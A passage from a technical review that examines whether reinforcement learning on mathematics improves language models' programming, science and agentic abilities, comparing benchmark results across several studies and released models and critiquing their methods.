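Contest programming involves a lot of mathematics, so part of the gain may come from better mathematical skill. To test this, Chen and colleagues sorted the v5 problems by topic, using another language model to label those without official tags. Math-only RL raised accuracy on every topic, most of all on mathematics, counting and combinatorics. Accuracy on simulation, string handling and graph problems improved substantially further after the models also trained on code.

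The 7B model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts. At one attempt, the lead was about 10 points on LiveCodeBench v6. This matches the gap between 34.1 and 44.1, so the lead belongs to the model that had also trained on code. After training on mathematics alone, the lead was 3.5 points. The result therefore can't show whether training on mathematics let the model produce programming solutions that it could not produce before.

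Chen and colleagues also compared their models with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which other researchers trained by SFT on mathematics alone. It scored well on AIME 2024 (76.3%) but only 19.3% on LiveCodeBench v5. This is consistent with the paired experiments, in which SFT on mathematics made models worse at programming. The size of the gap means little, though, because OpenMath-Nemotron-14B did not start from the distilled model that scored 53.1%, and the comparison does not include its score before mathematics training.

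A second project, *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), started from a 7B model that was even better at programming. The model had already gone through SFT on 3.1 million examples, mostly mathematics but also code and science. The researchers then ran RL on each subject separately and in combination. The table gives the scores.

| RL training | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
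|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 64.6 | 79.6 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics only | 68.6 | 83.1 | 61.3 |
| Code only | 70.8 | 79.2 | 59.7 |
| Science only | 63.7 | 77.7 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics, then code | 69.6 | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics and code mixed | 67.1 | 79.7 | 61.4 |

Math-only RL improved programming by 4.0 points, about 65% of the gain from code-only RL. Code-only RL did not improve mathematics, and science-only RL improved neither. The science run is a weak test of the subject because a language model judged the answers, which is noisier than checking them with a program. Mixing code problems into the mathematics improved programming less than mathematics alone, whereas a small share of code problems clearly helped in Cheng and colleagues' Qwen experiment.

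These differences are small, and Chaabane and colleagues report the best score each run reached, which overstates how well every run did. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.5 points is about one problem. Still, the team acted on the result by training the released model on mathematics alone in the RL stage, because adding a code stage lowered the average over its broader set of tests.

The team also re-estimated the difficulty of its code problems after the mathematics training and found that the model could now solve many problems that the earlier model could not. It had judged the difficulty of its mathematics problems from eight attempts each. If it used the same method for code, "could not solve" means only that the model failed eight times in a row. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, so a modest rise in reliability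 would be enough to produce this finding.

### Mathematics and code from the same starting point

In *Magistral* (2025), the company Mistral trained one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and another on code alone, then tested each on both subjects.

| RL training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

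Math-only RL added 15.6 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, which is 78% of what code-only RL added and the largest gain from math-only RL on that benchmark in any of these studies. Code-only RL added 17.5 points on mathematics, or 58% of the gain from training on mathematics itself.

The starting model probably explains much of the gain. Mistral doesn't name the model it used for this test, but its 24B model scored 52.2 on LiveCodeBench v5 after SFT on long reasoning, so a starting model that scored 22.7 had almost certainly not had that training. It was most likely Mistral Small 3, an ordinary assistant model that Mistral used as the starting point for its other RL runs at this size. Such a model can gain a lot from learning to work through a problem before answering, whatever the subject. In an analysis of one run at this size, Mistral found that the reward rose with the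 logarithm of the reply's length.

That would also explain the difference between Mistral's results and Falcon's. Code-only RL improved Mistral's model by 17.5 points in mathematics but did not improve Falcon-H1R, which had already learned to write long solutions and scored 79.6% on AIME 2025 before RL. If so, much of the transfer between subjects comes from a general habit of longer reasoning, and the 4 to 7 points gained by models that already have the habit are a better estimate of what mathematics itself contributes.

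### Runs in which programming got worse

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained both the pretrained and instruction-trained versions by GRPO on two kinds of mathematics. The first was 10,000 problems sampled from DeepScaleR, one of the collections Chen and colleagues had used. The second was 10,000 examples of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. They measured programming with HumanEval and with MBPP, a set of short exercises in writing Python functions.

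| Starting model | Mathematics problems | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 70.12 | 64.80 | 67.46 |
| Pretrained | DeepScaleR | 82.00 | 39.20 | 60.60 |
| Pretrained | Countdown | 23.78 | 35.40 | 29.59 |
| Pretrained | Both | 66.46 | 62.00 | 64.23 |
| Instruction-trained | None | 82.93 | 62.80 | 72.87 |
| Instruction-trained | DeepScaleR | 78.05 | 53.60 | 65.82 |
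| Instruction-trained | Countdown | 79.88 | 61.20 | 70.54 |
| Instruction-trained | Both | 80.49 | 54.40 | 67.44 |

All six math-only runs lowered the average programming score but raised the average on logic puzzles, from 9% to 21–24% for the pretrained model and from 21% to 26–27% for the other model. Li and colleagues concluded that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and often hurts coding.

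In the table, the pretrained model gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP after training on DeepScaleR, although both tests consist of writing short functions. A simple loss of programming skill is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had forgotten how to program would not improve so much on HumanEval. The team also prompted the tests differently, giving three worked examples with each MBPP exercise and none with HumanEval.

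The prompt template, meaning the wording around the question, also strongly affects these models' scores, as Li and colleagues showed in a separate experiment. They took the pretrained model after RL on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, and tested the same weights with three templates. The model scored 3.0% on MBPP with a blank template, 51.8% with the template from training, and 64.4% with Qwen's standard template. It had scored 64.8% before any training, so puzzle training appeared to lower its score by 13 points with the training template but by only 0.4 points with Qwen's. They did not repeat this check for the models trained on mathematics. Qwen's template was not always best, since the instruction-trained model scored 42.6% on MBPP with it and 62.8% with the training template.

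Training on Countdown lowered programming scores the most, but only for the pretrained model, whose HumanEval score fell from 70% to 24%. Every Countdown problem has the same form and the same kind of answer, so after twelve passes through them a model may treat any prompt as a Countdown problem. Adding DeepScaleR problems restored the HumanEval score to 66%. Adding code protected programming ability more. Training on mathematics and code together brought the pretrained model's programming average to 75.1, slightly above the 74.0 from code alone.

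The losses of the instruction-trained model are harder to dismiss, because it already followed instructions, the training and test templates matched, and its scores still fell on both tests in all three runs.

### What is special about mathematics

If RL on mathematics improves programming, it could be because mathematics teaches reasoning that is also useful in programming, or because almost any RL would have the same effect. Telling these explanations apart requires RL runs on other subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with 5,000 prompts per run, varying both the prompts and the source of the reward. Some runs used competition problems from MATH, with a program checking the answers. Others used questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, or ordinary chat requests. Chat requests have no correct answer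 to check, so a reward model trained on people's preferences scored each reply.

| RL training | MATH500 (4B) | HumanEval (4B) | MBPP (4B) | MATH500 (8B) | HumanEval (8B) | MBPP (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 68.4 | 32.9 | 43.1 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 65.7 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 79.8 | 88.4 | 66.4 |
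| Many fields, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 66.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 63.7 |

Every run raised programming scores by a wide margin, and training on mathematics had no clear advantage. Training on chat matched it on HumanEval and came within 5 points on MBPP. The two also matched on MATH500, a mathematics test. On AIME, the 4B model scored slightly higher after mathematics training than after chat training (14.3% against 11.7%), but the 8B model scored lower (13.5% against 15.7%).

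These improvements seem to have come too easily to be new programming skill. Before training, the larger model scored 32.9% on HumanEval and the smaller one 58.5%, but the larger model is unlikely to be the worse programmer. After training, both scored between 81% and 90%, whatever prompts were used. In a further run on chat, the 4B model reached 83.5% after about 1,000 prompts and 15 rounds of updates. This pattern would appear if the base models kept writing past the end of the function or put it in the wrong format, because any RL that taught them to reply cleanly would fix that. Yin and colleagues argue that the gains in mathematics reflect better reasoning, and their error analysis of MATH500 supports this, since under 2% of the base model's replies had wrongly formatted answers. But that analysis covered only mathematics, so it doesn't explain the much larger jump on HumanEval.

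They also ran SFT on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, which raised HumanEval from 58.5% to 62.2% and MBPP from 44.1% to 49.6%, while MATH500 fell to 65.8%. SFT on mathematics therefore doesn't always lower programming scores, at least for a base model whose scores start low.

The chat result has limits. Yin and colleagues capped replies at 3,072 tokens and tested short functions, not contest problems, and the reward model may have learned to recognise sound reasoning. The chat prompts also covered many subjects, whereas the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Within those limits, the experiment does not support the idea that mathematics is a uniquely good route to programming skill. The main evidence for that idea comes from Falcon-H1R, where mathematics improved contest programming and science did not, but the science run used the weaker reward. The practical advantages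 of mathematics are that answers are easy to check and hard problems are plentiful.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested how training on one subject affects performance in others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by GRPO on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on each subject raised MATH500 scores by 18 to 26 points. Mathematics improved scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, the least, by 9 points, compared with 13 for logic and 19 for puzzles. They did not test programming, so these results are only indirect evidence about code.

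The starting scores again make it unclear what the gains measure. Yang and colleagues recorded about 40% on MATH500 and 10% on GPQA before training, while Yin and colleagues recorded 71.6% and 43.4% for the same base model. Guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question, would give 25%. The model evidently failed to answer in a form that the scorer accepted, and some of the apparent transfer between subjects came from fixing this problem.

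The effects of training order are easier to trust, because the team compared models that had all trained on the subject being tested. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% and kept its mathematics score. In the reverse order, the mathematics training cut the GPQA score to 25.4%, which shows that math-only RL can erase a skill taught by earlier RL. The mathematics score also ended 5 points lower than after mathematics alone.

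It is not yet known whether the same happens to programming. Chen and colleagues and Chaabane and colleagues both trained on mathematics before code, which was the harmless order in the science experiment. The AceReason-Nemotron models had a final stage of mathematics training after the code stage. Their AIME scores changed, but the LiveCodeBench scores published for the released models are the same, to the decimal, as those after the code stage, so the team may have carried the old scores over.

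### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the math-only runs with their starting models and data. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Study | Starting model | Mathematics problems | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7B, after SFT on long solutions | 49,000, filtered | LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 → 44.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 14B, after SFT on long solutions | 49,000, filtered | LiveCodeBench v5 | 53.1 → 58.6 |
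| Chaabane and colleagues | 7B, after SFT on several subjects | Filtered by difficulty | LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.6 → 68.6 |
| *Magistral* | 24B, probably instruction-trained | Filtered (main set: 38,000) | LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.7 → 38.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 10,000 from DeepScaleR | HumanEval; MBPP | 70.1 → 82.0; 64.8 → 39.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 10,000 from DeepScaleR | HumanEval; MBPP | 82.9 → 78.0; 62.8 → 53.6 |
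| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 5,000 from MATH | HumanEval; MBPP | 58.5 → 82.9; 44.1 → 61.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 5,000 from MATH | HumanEval; MBPP | 32.9 → 87.2; 43.1 → 65.7 |

Model size doesn't explain why programming improved in some studies and got worse in others. Models with 7 billion weights had both results, and smaller and larger ones improved. The type of problem doesn't explain the difference either, since Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both drew on DeepScaleR, with opposite results. The amount of training is also a poor explanation. Li and colleagues' runs involved close to a million attempts, about sixteen times as many as the Yin runs, and the extra training might have pulled the model further from its starting point. But the math-only stages of AceReason-Nemotron were longer still, and programming improved.

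The starting model is a more promising explanation. Two of the three teams that tested on LiveCodeBench started with models already trained with SFT to reason at length and write programs in the expected format, so their gains of 4 to 7 points are unlikely to come from formatting. The scores of pretrained models rose or fell by 20 points or more, and they depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. The Qwen generation also changed, from 2.5 to 3, and nobody has separated the effect of this change from that of the other differences.

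The tests may also reward different behavior. Contest problems reward the long chains of reasoning that mathematics training encourages. Writing a five-line function needs little reasoning, and a model that now thinks at length before each answer has more chances to make a mistake or to put the function where the scorer won't find it. Running the six models from *Can One Domain Help Others?* on LiveCodeBench, and on MBPP with several templates, would test both explanations with little compute.

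Theory offers little help in predicting the outcome. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a guarantee for RLVR on new problems from the same source as the training problems, and they apply it to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward *R* on new problems satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

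$$R \ge \hat{R} - \left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here *R̂* is the average reward on *m* training problems with *n* attempts each, and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the change in the weights. With 10,000 problems, many attempts at each and δ at 5%, the guaranteed reward is about 6 points below *R̂* if the change fits in 100 bits, and about 19 points below if it takes 1,000. An ordinary RL run changes so many weights that the guarantee would be meaningless. The team therefore trained a full-strength model, then taught a heavily compressed version to imitate it. The compressed version kept between 84% and 97% of the accuracy.

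For a different subject, the guarantee requires marked problems from that subject, and the compression term disappears, leaving only the sampling error of the test. A model's success on mathematics problems therefore does not bound its score on programming problems, which has to be measured with a programming test.

The sampling error is considerable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*) for a test with *m* problems. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 9.6 points for HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and 5.5 points for MBPP, which has 500. This bound is conservative, and comparing two models problem by problem would usually detect smaller differences. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model's drops of 2.4 to 4.9 points on HumanEval are well within the margin, but two of its three drops on MBPP, 8.4 and 9.2 points, exceed it.

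## Surveys of released reasoning models

Most of the training runs described so far were experiments to test the effects of a particular kind of training. Researchers can also survey the many reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, that developers have released. They run each released model and its base model on the same tests, then look for what distinguishes the models that improved outside mathematics from those that did not. Surveys cover many developers and training recipes, but without the control over training that the paired experiments had.

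### Open models and their base models

Huan and colleagues tested over 20 open reasoning models alongside their controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. They concluded that most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains. The training method predicted which models did. On tests that need little reasoning, the Transferability Index was negative for all nine SFT models they list and positive for five of the six RL models.

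Because of the problems with that index, the raw scores are a better guide. The table gives these scores before and after training for the 14 listed models that other developers trained. The SimpleRL models and DAPO-Qwen-32B were trained only on mathematics problems, while General-Reasoner was trained on many subjects.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | HaluEval |
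|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 62.1 → 87.0 | 14.7 → 55.3 | 29.8 → 53.0 | 32.2 → 46.3 | 5.1 → 1.6 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | 72.8 → 88.4 | 32.9 → 55.6 | 23.4 → 47.6 | 80.0 → 47.7 | 64.6 → 0.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT | 72.8 → 90.0 | 32.9 → 65.2 | 23.4 → 66.8 | 80.0 → 41.4 | 64.6 → 0.9 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT | 72.8 → 75.8 | 32.9 → 10.7 | 23.4 → 41.4 | 80.0 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 14.3 |
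| Mistral-Small-24B-Reasoning | SFT | 71.2 → 89.6 | 26.4 → 34.6 | 49.3 → 66.8 | 81.8 → 24.7 | 72.4 → 4.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | SFT | 80.0 → 94.2 | 49.0 → 71.6 | 40.4 → 63.5 | 79.1 → 45.5 | 77.5 → 59.6 |
| S1.1-32B | SFT | 80.0 → 92.8 | 49.0 → 58.2 | 40.4 → 59.9 | 79.1 → 52.8 | 77.5 → 50.8 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | 80.0 → 86.4 | 49.0 → 58.7 | 40.4 → 62.3 | 79.1 → 75.9 | 77.5 → 71.2 |
| SimpleRL-1.5B | RL | 27.4 → 60.1 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 4.5 | 30.7 → 28.9 | 1.1 → 2.1 |
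| SimpleRL-7B | RL | 59.1 → 69.8 | 7.8 → 14.7 | 37.5 → 29.3 | 47.4 → 48.4 | 17.2 → 28.9 |
| SimpleRL-Llama-8B | RL | 13.1 → 24.3 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 2.4 → 5.6 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 2.9 → 1.8 |
| SimpleRL-14B | RL | 64.2 → 75.0 | 15.3 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 39.1 | 57.2 → 63.1 | 24.5 → 68.8 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | RL | 60.4 → 83.0 | 29.7 → 32.9 | 42.6 → 56.1 | 69.2 → 72.0 | 35.7 → 55.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 42.8 → 88.4 | 28.6 → 52.6 | 33.8 → 52.5 | 83.8 → 59.8 | 52.1 → 25.5 |

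All eight SFT models gained at least 17 points on GPQA, and seven gained on LiveCodeBench. Their losses were on IFEval and HaluEval, so "failed to carry their gains elsewhere" describes only part of the results. The programming gains conflict with the controlled experiments, where SFT on mathematics made Qwen3-14B-Base worse at programming. The difference probably comes from the data, since several of the surveyed models, including the OpenThinker series, also trained on worked programming solutions. The SFT half of the survey is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on mathematics in particular.

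The comparison between RL and SFT is also confounded by the starting models. All six RL models started from pretrained models, while seven of the eight SFT models started from instruction-trained ones, whose scores could fall much further on a test of following instructions. The one SFT model with a pretrained start, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is the only one whose IFEval score rose. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RL, had the highest starting IFEval score of all 14 models and lost 24 points. The survey alone therefore would not establish that SFT causes the losses, though the controlled experiments also suggest that it does.

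The same data suggest that a low score does not always mean a model has forgotten a skill. Huan and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's own finished version of the model, with its thinking mode on and off. It scored 42.9% on IFEval and 5.5% on HaluEval with thinking on, and 90.5% and 70.7% with thinking off. The weights are identical in both modes, so the model had the skills, and its long chain of reasoning either made the answers worse or kept the scoring program from recognizing them. Models trained on a stronger model's chains of reasoning may have learned the same behavior without a setting to turn it off.

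### Eighteen models on sixteen benchmarks

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed only models trained by RL. They collected 466 reasoning models from Hugging Face and confirmed that 31 had been through RL. They kept the 12 that had disclosed RL data, 1.5 to 8 billion weights and a base model that could already follow instructions, then added one more model family and some larger versions to reach 18. They tested each model and its base on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming, and five in what the team calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

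On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects their RL training covered and lost 3.19 points in the others. However, eight of the 18 models scored lower than their base models even in the subject they had trained on, and the changes in other subjects ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points.

Some of the largest score changes are unlikely to reflect changes in skill. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model specialised in programming, scored 5.0% on the short exercises of MBPP before RL and 81.7% after it. Hu and colleagues included its family as an exception to their selection rule, which was meant to exclude pretrained models of this kind. Most likely, the base model could already write the functions but did not present them in a form the scorer accepted.

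Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, and lost 0.27 on knowledge questions. The team concluded that RL gains carry over only between subjects with a similar structure of reasoning. To support this, they had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning as planning, executing, checking and so on. The mix of steps in mathematics was closer to the mix in programming (a divergence of 0.18) than to the mix in knowledge questions (0.29).

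The survey also reports a gain of 21.4 points in mathematics for models trained on knowledge-intensive subjects, but the individual scores do not support this. Both finance models fell on three of the four mathematics tests, and the larger one dropped from 67.5% to 22.1% on AIME 2024. The large gain in mathematics came from a model listed under instruction following, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME. Instruction-following training is unlikely to have caused that rise, and other training between the Llama base and the released model is a more likely cause.

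Five of the 18 models trained only on mathematics in the RL stage, so these are the five relevant to transfer from mathematics. FinBench tests financial problems, and MedQA tests medical ones.

| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP | MedQA | FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.2 → 89.2 | 17.5 → 23.0 | 65.2 → 71.3 | 47.4 → 51.1 | 26.1 → 24.2 | 52.0 → 54.7 |
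| STILL-3-1.5B | 84.2 → 86.2 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 65.2 → 62.2 | 47.4 → 51.8 | 26.1 → 24.5 | 52.0 → 54.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 84.2 → 84.6 | 17.5 → 14.7 | 65.2 → 62.2 | 47.4 → 46.8 | 26.1 → 23.1 | 52.0 → 52.9 |
| OREAL-7B | 81.6 → 80.2 | 5.0 → 6.8 | 35.4 → 49.4 | 20.4 → 80.9 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 13.8 → 36.1 |
| OREAL-32B | 88.6 → 89.8 | 17.7 → 16.5 | 65.2 → 10.4 | 71.8 → 72.4 | 15.6 → 18.3 | 33.2 → 33.7 |

The paper reports that mathematics-trained models gained an average of 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming, with each test weighted by its number of questions. The average programming gain across these five models is only about half a point if the seven programming tests are weighted equally. Both averages combine very different cases. OREAL-7B gained 60 points on MBPP while its MATH500 score fell slightly, and OREAL-32B lost 55 points on HumanEval while its MBPP score stayed about the same,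 so both look like changes in how the models present their code.

Two of the five models improved clearly in mathematics. They shared a base model, but their programming results differed. DeepScaleR-1.5B gained 5.4 points in mathematics and improved on all seven programming tests. STILL-3-1.5B gained 4.3 points in mathematics but improved on only one programming test, MBPP, and did worse on four. The other three models changed by less than a point in mathematics, so they had little or no gain to transfer.

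### One small model, trained three ways

To avoid such differences between recipes, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-weight model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained three copies with GRPO, each for one pass through 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions from many other subjects, with mathematics and code filtered out.

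| Benchmark | Base | Mathematics RL | Code RL | Knowledge RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
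| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Math-only RL raised LiveCodeBench by 2.8 points and both tests of short functions by about 4, the same direction of change as in the longer runs on bigger models. Code-only RL transferred less well to math, lowering GSM8K by 4.7 points. It even lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval, and USACO, an olympiad-level programming test where the score fell from 5.2% to zero.

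The mathematics-trained copy lost 1.81 points over all twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, a statistically significant decline that the paper presents as a failure to generalize. But the declines came from FinBench and MedQA, while scores on law and fact-checking barely moved. All three copies declined on both FinBench and MedQA, and the copy trained on knowledge questions declined most, so the cause was not specific to mathematics.

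Repeating the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave the opposite result outside mathematics, a significant gain of 1.41 points. The MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while the MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Hu and colleagues count this run as confirming their result because the gain in mathematics was larger, at 6.47 points. That is fair if they claim only that RL helps most in the subject it trains on, but the run does not support the stronger claim that the gains vanish elsewhere.

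The two surveys agree most closely on questions that depend on knowing facts. Across the five math-only RL models in each survey, scores on medical exam questions (HeadQA in one, MedQA in the other) rose or fell by no more than about four points, which suggests that RL on competition problems does not teach medical facts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its mixed training

The models that made RL on mathematics famous are much larger, and their developers trained them on more than mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* lists its reasoning problems by subject: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests plus 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Mathematics is about 30% of these. For the final model, DeepSeek added 66,000 general requests, used only in the last 400 steps of RL.

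The list doesn't quite account for R1-Zero, the version trained without SFT. Its training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies around 208,000 distinct questions, over twice the number of reasoning problems on the list.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.5 |
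| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero scored 78% on AIME and was strong in science and in programming contests, for which it had trained on thousands of problems, but it was weak at following instructions. It scored only 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. A later intermediate version of R1 scored 44.8%, and DeepSeek credits the supervised data on code engineering that it added at that point. Skill in mathematics and contest programming therefore did not remove the need for separate training on more ordinary programming work.

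DeepSeek reported that R1 showed no great improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software-engineering benchmarks. It had not applied large-scale RL extensively to software engineering because checking each attempt takes too long. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek expected both abilities to improve once it trained on them directly, and did not suggest that more training on mathematics would improve them.

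### What the developers say about their olympiad models

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points without tools or internet access. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medalists graded them for OpenAI, not for an outside body. Willison (2025) collected the researchers' comments in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Alexander Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computation at the time of answering, rather than a narrow method made for the task. Noam Brown called it a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques that make models better at tasks whose results are hard to verify.

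Jerry Tworek, also of OpenAI, said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and described it as a general base model with continued training (The Decoder, 2025). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary of an interview with the team, contrasts their approach with formal verification tools.

Google DeepMind moved from specialised systems to a general one. Its silver-medal systems of 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, combined a language model with classic search algorithms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). In July 2025 DeepMind announced a gold-medal score for an advanced version of Gemini, its general model, which worked in natural language throughout. DeepMind says it gave this version extra RL on problem-solving and theorem-proving data,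 a curated collection of good solutions, and some hints on approaching olympiad problems.

In these statements, OpenAI and DeepMind say that a general model, using general methods, became very good at mathematics. They don't show the reverse, that training on mathematics improves a model's general abilities. "Very little IMO-specific work" could also be true of a model that had a great deal of training on other mathematics. The quoted remarks don't include the olympiad model's scores on programming or any other subject, before or after training, and the researchers were describing their own product on the day of its success.

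### Why the large models cannot isolate mathematics

DeepSeek at least published a list of the subjects it trained on. OpenAI did not for o1, and its statements about the olympiad model are no more specific. An outsider who sees such a model improve at both mathematics and programming can't tell whether the improvement in mathematics contributed to the improvement in programming or the developer trained on both.

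Agentic training is another rival explanation, since developers now also train models on long tasks with tools. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model with 122 billion weights that scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro after training on 363 long office tasks, none of them in software engineering. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), RL on coding tasks with tools raised scores on all six agentic benchmarks tested, with a 4.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores rose by 7.6 to 20.0 points on the four benchmarks released after the team had collected its training data.

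Some of the gains in programming may also come from training on ordinary chat requests, which nearly matched RL on mathematics in the runs by Yin and colleagues.

A large developer could settle much of this by publishing one model's scores from just before and after a stage of math-only RL. Mistral did this for its 24-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues did it for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The o1 and olympiad announcements included no comparable pair of scores.

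## Planning, tool use and long multi-step tasks

Nearly every score so far comes from a test that needs one reply, such as a number, a short program or a choice among four options. People who worry about what a mathematically trained system might do are usually thinking of a system that carries out work. Researchers call this agentic ability, but they use the phrase for at least three different skills. Some tests ask written questions about plans. Others let the model call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, while it works on one problem. The most demanding tests have the model act over many steps in an environment that changes as it acts, such as a code repository or a shopping site, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Researchers have tested math-only RL on written planning questions and tool calls, but nearly all the evidence on long tasks in changing environments is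 indirect.

### Written questions about plans

After math-only RL, Qwen3-14B-Base gained about 12 points on ACPBench in the paired experiment with the more sensible baseline, while Gemma lost about 4. So mathematical training doesn't reliably help even with written planning questions. An agent in a code repository also has to find out what the situation is and notice when an action has failed, which written questions don't require.

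*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether skill at judging actions transfers to carrying them out, although it used no mathematics. The experiment covered three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding and buying a product) and ScienceWorld (laboratory experiments). In the first stage of training, the model saw one moment from an expert's record of a task and two candidate actions in random order, the expert's and one proposed by the untrained model. GRPO rewarded the model for picking the expert's action. The model did not carry out any actions in this stage.

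The team then had the model act in the environments. The table compares the untrained model, the model after this judging stage, and a separate copy trained with SFT to imitate the expert's actions. Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B are open models with 8 and 7 billion weights.

| Test | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, judging | Qwen, imitation | Olmo, untrained | Olmo, judging | Olmo, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
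| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 50.0 | 62.1 | 85.7 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 62.6 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | 39.3 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 57.0 |
| WebShop | 15.5 | 21.5 | 28.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 12.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 18.7 | 30.0 | 21.9 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 8.1 |

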